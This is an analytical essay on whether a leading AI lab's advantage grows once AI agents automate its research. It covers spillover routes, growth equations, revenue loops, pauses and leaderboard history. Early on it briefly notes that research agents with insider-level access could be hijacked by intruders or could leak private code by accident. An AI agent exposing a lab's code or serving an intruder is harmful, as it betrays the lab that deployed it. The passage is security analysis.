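A person who works out why a training run failed may write only one line about it, but an AI doing the same work usually leaves its code and a log of every command and result. Someone who copies those files gets a record of the failures as well as the successes, and doesn't need the tacit skill that Collins found laser builders had to learn from each other.

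Theft can therefore transfer the method itself all at once. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports a case from before agents did much research. AI agents that do research give intruders another way in. Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. An intruder who took control of one might reach far more than any single employee knows. An agent could also expose something by accident, such as by including private code in a question on a public site.

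At the lab whose AI researchers made 100 times as many discoveries as before, each discovery had a 13 percent chance of leaving within a year through job moves. Intruders who copied the lab's whole archive once every eight years would take about as much on average, but rivals would get nothing for seven years and then everything the lab had at the time.

The same records are easier to secure than a person's memory. A lab can store them on isolated machines, log who opens each file and withdraw access in seconds, but it can't make a former employee forget. Keeping knowledge in files may therefore reduce leaks at a careful lab but make them much larger at a careless one.

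### Finding the same thing separately

A rival may not need the lab's files if its own AI researchers have the same ideas. Suppose there are 10,000 possible changes to a training method, and two labs each have the compute to test 1,000. If they choose at random, they will have about 100 tests in common, so each lab will find about a tenth of the other's improvements. If their AI researchers have similar judgment and both choose from the same 2,000 favourites, they will have about 500 tests in common, so each lab will find about half of the other's improvements without seeing its files.

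In METR's NanoGPT runs, running the same agent again added little to the first run's gains. This is some reason to expect overlap in what AI researchers discover, at least when they are copies of one model, as they nearly would be if two labs rented them from the same company. Models from different labs vary more, though they learn from much of the same public text, and distillation makes them more alike. Each lab's earlier results would also lead its AI researchers to different questions.

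This route favours rivals with plenty of compute. If the second lab has enough compute to test only 100 of the same 2,000 favoured ideas, it finds about 5 percent of what the first lab finds. Similar AI researchers may therefore keep large labs close to each other while small ones fall behind.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Laws so far seem to have revealed more about labs' finances than their methods. MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic disclosed their compute spending because they wanted to sell shares to the public. Court cases can reveal more, as Musk's testimony about xAI did. A patent application has to describe the invention, but a lab that prefers secrecy doesn't have to apply.

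If the law required the progress reports that OpenAI wants, rivals would learn how far ahead a lab was and perhaps how much of its research was automated. That might persuade them to try automating their own research, but they wouldn't learn the methods. Regulators could ask for more detail in private, although each extra copy of a lab's secrets would also need protecting.

### A short lag doesn't prove that methods have spread

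The four-month lag of open models is estimated from models that outsiders could test, so it doesn't prove that the leaders' internal methods reach everyone within four months. Epoch AI warns that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, and its data include a Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, labeled "unreleased" and without a score. If a leader uses its models internally for three months before release and its follower releases at once, a four-month public lag means a seven-month lag inside the labs.

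Even an accurate measure of the lag wouldn't show how the follower kept up. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the second figure speculative. By those estimates, Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithms everywhere become three times as efficient each year, six months of progress explains a factor of about 1.7, leaving a nearly sevenfold difference in compute unexplained.

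Moonshot may have learned OpenAI's methods, found better ones of its own or trained on other labs' outputs. Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude through 3.4 million exchanges, and a several-fold gain from distillation alone could explain most of the remainder. The estimate for GPT-5 may also be wrong. A technical report in which the follower describes a method, together with experiments comparing models trained with and without it and without any rival's outputs, would be better evidence that the method had spread.

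### The routes compared

The last column is mostly judgment, because direct evidence on how automation changes these routes is scarce.

| Route | What passes | How quickly | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The method | Months, to test it and train a model | Fewer papers from leaders, faster use by readers |
| Open weights | A working model and its design | At once to run, months to build on | Stronger while labs keep releasing them |
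| Products and announcements | Knowledge that a result is possible | Months | Stronger for visible results, weak for hidden savings |
| Distillation | Outputs, and some of the ability behind them | Outputs within a day, then training time | Stronger, unless labs withhold their best models |
| Rented AI researchers | Research labour | From the first day of access | Automation creates it, and delay or refusal narrows it |
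| Suppliers, clouds and evaluators | Hints about direction and capability | Unknown | Unclear |
| Theft and accidents | Possibly everything on file | At once | More to copy, but easier to lock away |
| Independent discovery | Nothing, but the rival has the same idea | Sooner as research speeds up | Stronger between labs with similar compute |
| Required disclosure | Mostly spending and progress | When a filing or a court requires it | Depends on future law |

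## Work out whether a lead grows, holds or shrinks

Suppose first that all these routes are closed. Two labs have fully automated their research, learn nothing from each other and have the same fixed compute. One is six months ahead.

### A head start on equal compute

AI researchers supply all the research effort in these labs. Let K be the compute that runs them. A lab whose methods are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so its research effort is K × A. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

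growth rate = K^λ × A^(λ−β)

As before, λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The equation assumes that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold the AI researchers back.

With K fixed, the growth rate depends only on A, so the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. The time lead stays constant, as it did at twelve months for Ash and Birch.

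The capability lead depends on λ − β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts λ − β at 0.39 and uses a current doubling time of 4.5 months for efficiency. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader is on those figures, and how that changes if the pace stays constant or slows instead.

| Months after the leader automates | Progress slows (λ − β = −0.39) | Steady pace (0) | Progress speeds up (0.39) |
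|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4× | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| 12 | 1.9× | 2.5× | 4.9× |
| 15 | 1.8× | 2.5× | 10.5× |
| 17 | 1.7× | 2.5× | 35× |

The time lead is six months in every cell, but after a year and a half of accelerating progress, two labs six months apart could have very different abilities. The table stops at month 17 because the formula gives infinite efficiency, which no lab can reach, in month 19.

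### Twice the compute

Now let compute grow at the same rate in both labs, with the leader always having m times as much as the follower. If r is below 1, better algorithms slow a lab's growth while extra compute speeds it up, and each lab settles at the pace where the two effects cancel. Both settle at the same pace, because their compute grows equally fast. Setting their growth rates equal gives

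m^λ × (ratio of efficiencies)^(λ−β) = 1

so the long-run ratio of efficiencies is m^(λ/(β−λ)), which is the same as m^(r/(1−r)).

For labs with only human researchers, staff L replaces K × A and the growth rate is L^λ × A^(−β). The same steps then give a ratio of m^r.

| r | Human-staffed, twice the staff | Automated, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 1.7× | 16× |
| 0.9 | 1.9× | 512× |
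| 1 | 2× | No limit |

With automation, the same twofold compute advantage produces a much larger capability lead, especially when r is close to 1. But the long-run time lead is the same for every r below 1. On the long-run path, a lab's efficiency depends only on its compute, so the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has doubled, which takes six months if compute doubles every six months. At r = 0.8, efficiency doubles every month and a half, or four times in six months, so the leader is 16 times as efficient as the follower.

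The gap takes time to open. Suppose two equal labs are on the long-run path when one of them suddenly doubles its compute and keeps that advantage. With λ at 1 and compute doubling every six months, the lead develops like this:

| Months since the extra compute arrived | Ratio at r = 0.5 | Ratio at r = 0.8 | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5× | 5.1× | 3.5 months |
| 12 | 1.75× | 9.4× | 4.8 months |
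| 24 | 1.9× | 14× | 5.7 months |
| Long run | 2× | 16× | 6 months |

At r = 1 or more, the lead also grows when measured in months. Suppose r and λ both equal 1, compute is fixed, and the follower triples its efficiency every year. A leader with twice the compute improves ninefold a year, so it is three times as efficient as the follower after one year and nine times after two. The follower reaches the leader's first-year level one year later than the leader did, and its second-year level two years later.

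These formulas use each lab's own compute, so the follower could change the result by buying more. If the follower has less compute today but its compute grows faster than the leader's, m shrinks and so does the lead.

### How much to trust the estimate

In the isolated case, it therefore matters most whether r is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues use earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, when a lab would make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks.

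With these values, a lab with twice the compute improves 2.64 (2 to the power 1.4) times as fast as an equally advanced rival. If both start level, the leader is about 37 times as efficient after six months, and the follower needs almost ten more months to reach the same point.

That result shouldn't carry much weight. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, though one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. The 90 percent credible intervals for r are also wide:

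- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three include values below 1, where a fixed ratio of compute gives a limited lead.

The data also come from a period when compute grew quickly. If bigger training runs produced some of the gains counted as software progress, the true r is lower. But r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and better AI researchers may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones. The number of researchers is also uncertain, because Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in each field. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed and their number grew at a different rate, the estimate could be too high or too low.

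More than 20 people wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that an intelligence explosion deserves urgent preparation, but that doesn't make the 0.39 figure more precise, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### When labs learn from each other

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a way to add spillovers. A small improvement raises a lab's later research productivity but also uses up some of the easier ideas. Dividing the first effect by the second gives a reproduction number. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. For an isolated lab that follows the growth equation above, this number is r.

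For several labs, Burtsev arranges the gains in a matrix. Each diagonal entry is a lab's own gain, the effect of its improvements on its own later research. The other entries are cross gains, the effects of one lab's improvements on another's research. Improvements amplify across the whole group if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, which can happen even if every lab's own gain is below 1.

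This test concerns the group's progress, so it doesn't show what happens to a lead. For two equal labs, we can derive that from the same matrix, though Burtsev's paper doesn't do so. Let a be each lab's own gain and b the cross gain in each direction. Adding the two labs' equations shows that their common level amplifies if a + b exceeds 1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows only if a − b exceeds 1, because an idea that crosses over raises the common level but reduces the gap.

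The next table shows how the pace, the capability gap and the time lead change each time ideas become twice as hard to find. At β = 1.01, that happens about once per doubling of efficiency. The pace changes by a factor of 2^(a+b−1), and the capability gap, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of efficiencies, by 2^(a−b−1). The time lead is the gap divided by the pace, so it changes by a factor of 2^(−2b). These formulas apply only while the gap is small.

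| Own gain, cross gain | a + b | a − b | Pace | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.19× | 1.11× | 0.93× |
| 1.2, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.41× | 0.93× | 0.66× |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.07× | 0.71× | 0.66× |

In the first row, very few ideas pass between the labs, and the capability gap grows while both accelerate. In the second, each lab could keep accelerating alone, but both accelerate faster with the other's ideas, and the gap closes. In the third, neither could accelerate without the other's ideas.

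The time lead shrinks in all three rows. With equal compute, any spillover reduces the follower's lag in months, even when the capability gap widens.

The difference between a + b and a − b also limits what we can infer about a lead from the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill studied whole fields, where researchers learn from each other, so their r is probably closer to a + b than to a single lab's own gain. If a + b is 1.39 for two equal labs, a − b exceeds 1 only if the lab's own gain is at least 86 percent of the total. With ten equal labs, the threshold is about 75 percent. In the earlier example where every lab automated and spillovers halved, the company's own share of progress was 46 percent. That example used guessed numbers, and a share of progress isn't exactly a share of feedback, but it suggests that leads could easily shrink even if r for the field is well above 1.

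Burtsev simulates a similar contrast with three labs in each of two scenarios. In the closed scenario, the labs exchange few ideas, the leader's own gain is exactly 1, and the gaps between the labs slowly widen. In the open one, every lab's own gain is below 1, but the labs exchange many ideas. Although the open group puts in 20 percent less research effort, its fastest lab gets from human-level AI to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed group. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, so these times aren't forecasts. But a lab that keeps its ideas to itself may protect its lead and still progress more slowly than it would in an open group.

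Development cycles also limit how fast a gap can widen. An improvement must be tested, and often needs a new training run, before it can help produce the next one. In Burtsev's model, a disturbance with reproduction number R can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. In the first row of the table, R for the gap is 1.15, so with a half-year cycle the gap can grow by at most 32 percent a year.

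Chan and colleagues also say that long training runs, which can take three months or more, could slow progress. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, a three-month run would finish with methods more than six doublings out of date. Labs could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much that would help.

### Revenue that buys compute

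So far we have treated the leader's compute advantage as fixed. But a better model can also bring in more customers, and the lab can spend the revenue on chips for more research. Suppose each one percent advantage in algorithmic efficiency gives a lab h percent more compute relative to its rival. With this loop, the long-run ratio becomes m^(r/(1−r(1+h))).

No estimate of h seems to exist, but a value of 0.25 shows how sensitive the result is. For a lab that starts with twice the compute:

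| r | Without the revenue loop | With h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2.5× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 49× |
| 0.8 | 16× | No limit |

The revenue loop can therefore make a lead compound even when research alone would not. This gives some support to the view that leads will grow, and the loop would work with human researchers as well.

The loop from revenue to chips is slow, though. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so money from a better model this autumn may not become extra chips until late 2027 or 2028. If progress accelerated as Chan and colleagues calculate, its pace would rise tenfold in about the same time, and the chips would arrive too late to affect the lead much. If progress accelerated more slowly, the loop could repeat several times.

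Revenue also doesn't always follow capability. A slightly worse model may win customers by being cheaper, and a lab with a rich parent company can buy compute without earning the money from AI. Investors may also fund a lab that is behind because they expect it to catch up.

### When chips and power run short

More money buys more compute only if somebody can supply it. When chips are scarce, a leader that outbids its rivals gets more chips and leaves fewer for them. But if new data centres or power stations take years to build, the leader's higher revenue may not buy it extra compute for a long time.

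Burtsev treats hardware as a limit on which systems a lab can run, separate from how fast its software improves. In one scenario, available compute starts at twice what human-level AI needs and grows by about 28 percent a year, while far superhuman AI needs 100 times as much as human-level AI. Hardware takes 15.6 years to reach the level needed for far superhuman AI, whereas software progress alone would have taken 11.8 years. While the leader waits for hardware, a follower with the same amount could reach the same limit and run equally capable systems. If the leader has more hardware, the remaining gap would reflect that advantage.

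The scenario's growth rate is very low by recent standards. If capacity doubled every six months, the same 50-fold increase would take less than three years. The result is useful mainly for showing that an advantage in algorithms can grow without producing an equal advantage in use.

### A late start with more chips

Growing compute helps a follower even if it never has more than the leader at the same moment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains this with what it calls the replay identity. A lab that starts a year late has more chips at each stage than the first lab had, four times as many if compute doubles every six months. If the first lab used half of its compute for capability research, the late lab can retrace the same path exactly one year behind with one eighth of its own.

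Gan uses this to ask how a leader could spend time on safety research first and develop stronger models later. Gan's model doesn't include a rival, but the same arithmetic applies to a follower with as much compute as the leader. The follower can stay a year behind and keep most of its chips free for customers, or put the usual half of them into research and catch up.

In Gan's scenario, the first lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If a lab a year behind uses half of its compute for research, it makes the same progress in 11.2 months and finishes about 5 months after the leader instead of 12. This calculation is ours, and it assumes that the follower's models are as useful for research at each stage as the leader's were.

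The earlier result that a time lead stays fixed when labs have equal compute therefore applies only if that compute is constant. If r is below 1, λ is 1 and both labs' compute doubles every six months, a six-month lead falls to 3.5 months after half a year and to less than two months after a year. It eventually disappears, because the efficiencies of labs with equal compute converge in the long run.

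When r is above 1, growing compute still shortens the follower's time lag, but the leader's capability advantage can grow during the months that remain.

### What a pause does to a lead

A leader can also choose to give up some of its lead. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing. Both figures can be right if the first measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. The rival would then take about a year to cover what the leader covered in four to eight months, perhaps because it has less compute.

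How much capability a lab loses by pausing depends on how fast algorithms are improving at the time. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, an isolated lab that stops for two weeks ends up with algorithms about 7 percent less efficient than they would have been. At ten times that pace, the same pause leaves them about half as efficient as they would have been. This is one reason a lab might agree to pause early but refuse once progress accelerates.

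A lab that stops work on one model can still continue other research. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August 2026, work on other models used most of the compute this freed in one set of training workloads. The company probably lost some progress on its strongest models while continuing other research. Outsiders can't tell how much that changed its lead, because compute figures don't show what the displaced runs would have found.

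A pause in releases may protect a lead, since rivals can't distil or rent a model that the lab uses only internally. An observer would have to know whether the lab stopped training, stopped using its best automated researchers or only stopped selling access to them to judge how the pause affects the lead. If two rivals stop everything for the same period and their compute doesn't change, the gap between them stays the same.

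### How often the leader has changed

Public models provide a rough check on these calculations. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leading model held it for about seven weeks.

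The 17 are leading models, as Epoch AI explains, and many of them came from the company that was already ahead. In Epoch AI's later list of record holders, the leading company changed nine times over the same period, and OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time. Three of OpenAI's leads lasted between 180 and 216 days. The seven-week median understates how long companies led, because OpenAI ended several of its own models' leads by releasing better ones.

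Some of these changes depend on small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. Its July analysis put GPT-5.5 Pro first at the end of June, but its later list puts Claude Fable 5 0.8 points ahead from 9 June.

If a lead is growing, the gap between the best company and the next should also widen. Except in the last row, the gaps in the table come from that later list and are as of the day the leading model came out. The last row's gap comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* and is as of mid-September.

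| Date | Best model | Best from another company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 7.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
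| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2 |

These gaps don't widen steadily. At 14 points a year, the September gap equals less than two months of progress. Astra scores higher in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 is three points ahead in software engineering, which may matter more for automated research.

This is decent evidence that no company's public lead compounded fast enough to keep rivals from catching up through September 2026. It is weak evidence about what would happen with full automation, because people still directed nearly all the research that produced these models. The scores also reflect both better algorithms and larger training runs, so a lab could have had a growing algorithmic lead that its rivals offset with more compute.

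The public record also doesn't show which lab had the best internal model. Epoch AI's data list an early preview of Claude Mythos without a score, so Anthropic may have been closer to OpenAI in spring 2026 than the 5.8-point gap suggests. If labs start keeping their best automated researchers internal for longer, the public record could show frequent changes of leader while one lab's private lead grows. A lab could also lead publicly only because it releases its models sooner than a stronger rival does.

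### Will leads compound?

For isolated labs, the argument that leads compound is the stronger one. In the equation, even a small advantage in compute grows without limit if r is above 1, and revenue can lower that threshold. Epoch AI also expects that companies with more compute could widen the capability gap by running more AI researchers, even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, it judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

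Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The time lead wouldn't have to grow for this to happen. In the first table, a constant six-month lead gave a 35-fold advantage in efficiency by month 17. A state that could act within those six months might not care that its rival would later reach the same level.

People who doubt that leads feed on themselves can point to the spread of ideas and to the record of past leads. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, suggests that if the best model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. A small edge in a product can still matter if it makes research faster, and percentages of an index score are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. But the gaps in points also show little sign of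 a winner taking all.

Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that a lab may be unable to divide its research among millions of AI researchers, coordinate their work and put the results back together. If so, a leader with twice the compute would get much less than twice the useful effort. Chan and colleagues also caution that researchers have tested the growth equations only at growth of a few percent a year.

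Burtsev's model suggests that a lead could grow and then shrink. As a lab approaches the limits of its present methods, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much faster, and the lab's reproduction number falls below 1. The leader reaches those limits first, so a follower may catch up while the leader waits for the next breakthrough. A new kind of AI model could start another period of acceleration, but the previous leader may not be the one to find it.

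The two sides would disagree less if they stated which lead they meant. Someone who expects a fixed six-month lead to become decisive and someone who expects rivals to stay six months behind could both be right. They actually disagree about whether one lab's own gain exceeds its cross gain by more than 1, and whether six months would be long enough to use the advantage.

### Fast progress is not a growing lead

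AI can improve quickly without the leader pulling away, though the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. GPT-4's year-long lead had ended just before that, and no model since has led for even 100 days.

To tell whether a lead is growing, we need to know the follower's rate of progress as well as the leader's. Suppose the leader is five points ahead. If it gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 15, the gap closes in five years. If they gain 4 and 3 points instead, the gap doubles over the same period, even though both are progressing much more slowly.

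Evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development wouldn't show that a lead is growing either. In the example with an own gain of 1.2 and a cross gain of 0.3, progress amplifies itself while the follower catches up. Burtsev also points out that rapid progress can come from more compute or human effort, without any self-amplification. To find out whether a lead is growing, an observer has to compare both labs at the same dates, measure the gap in months as well as capability, and include unreleased models.
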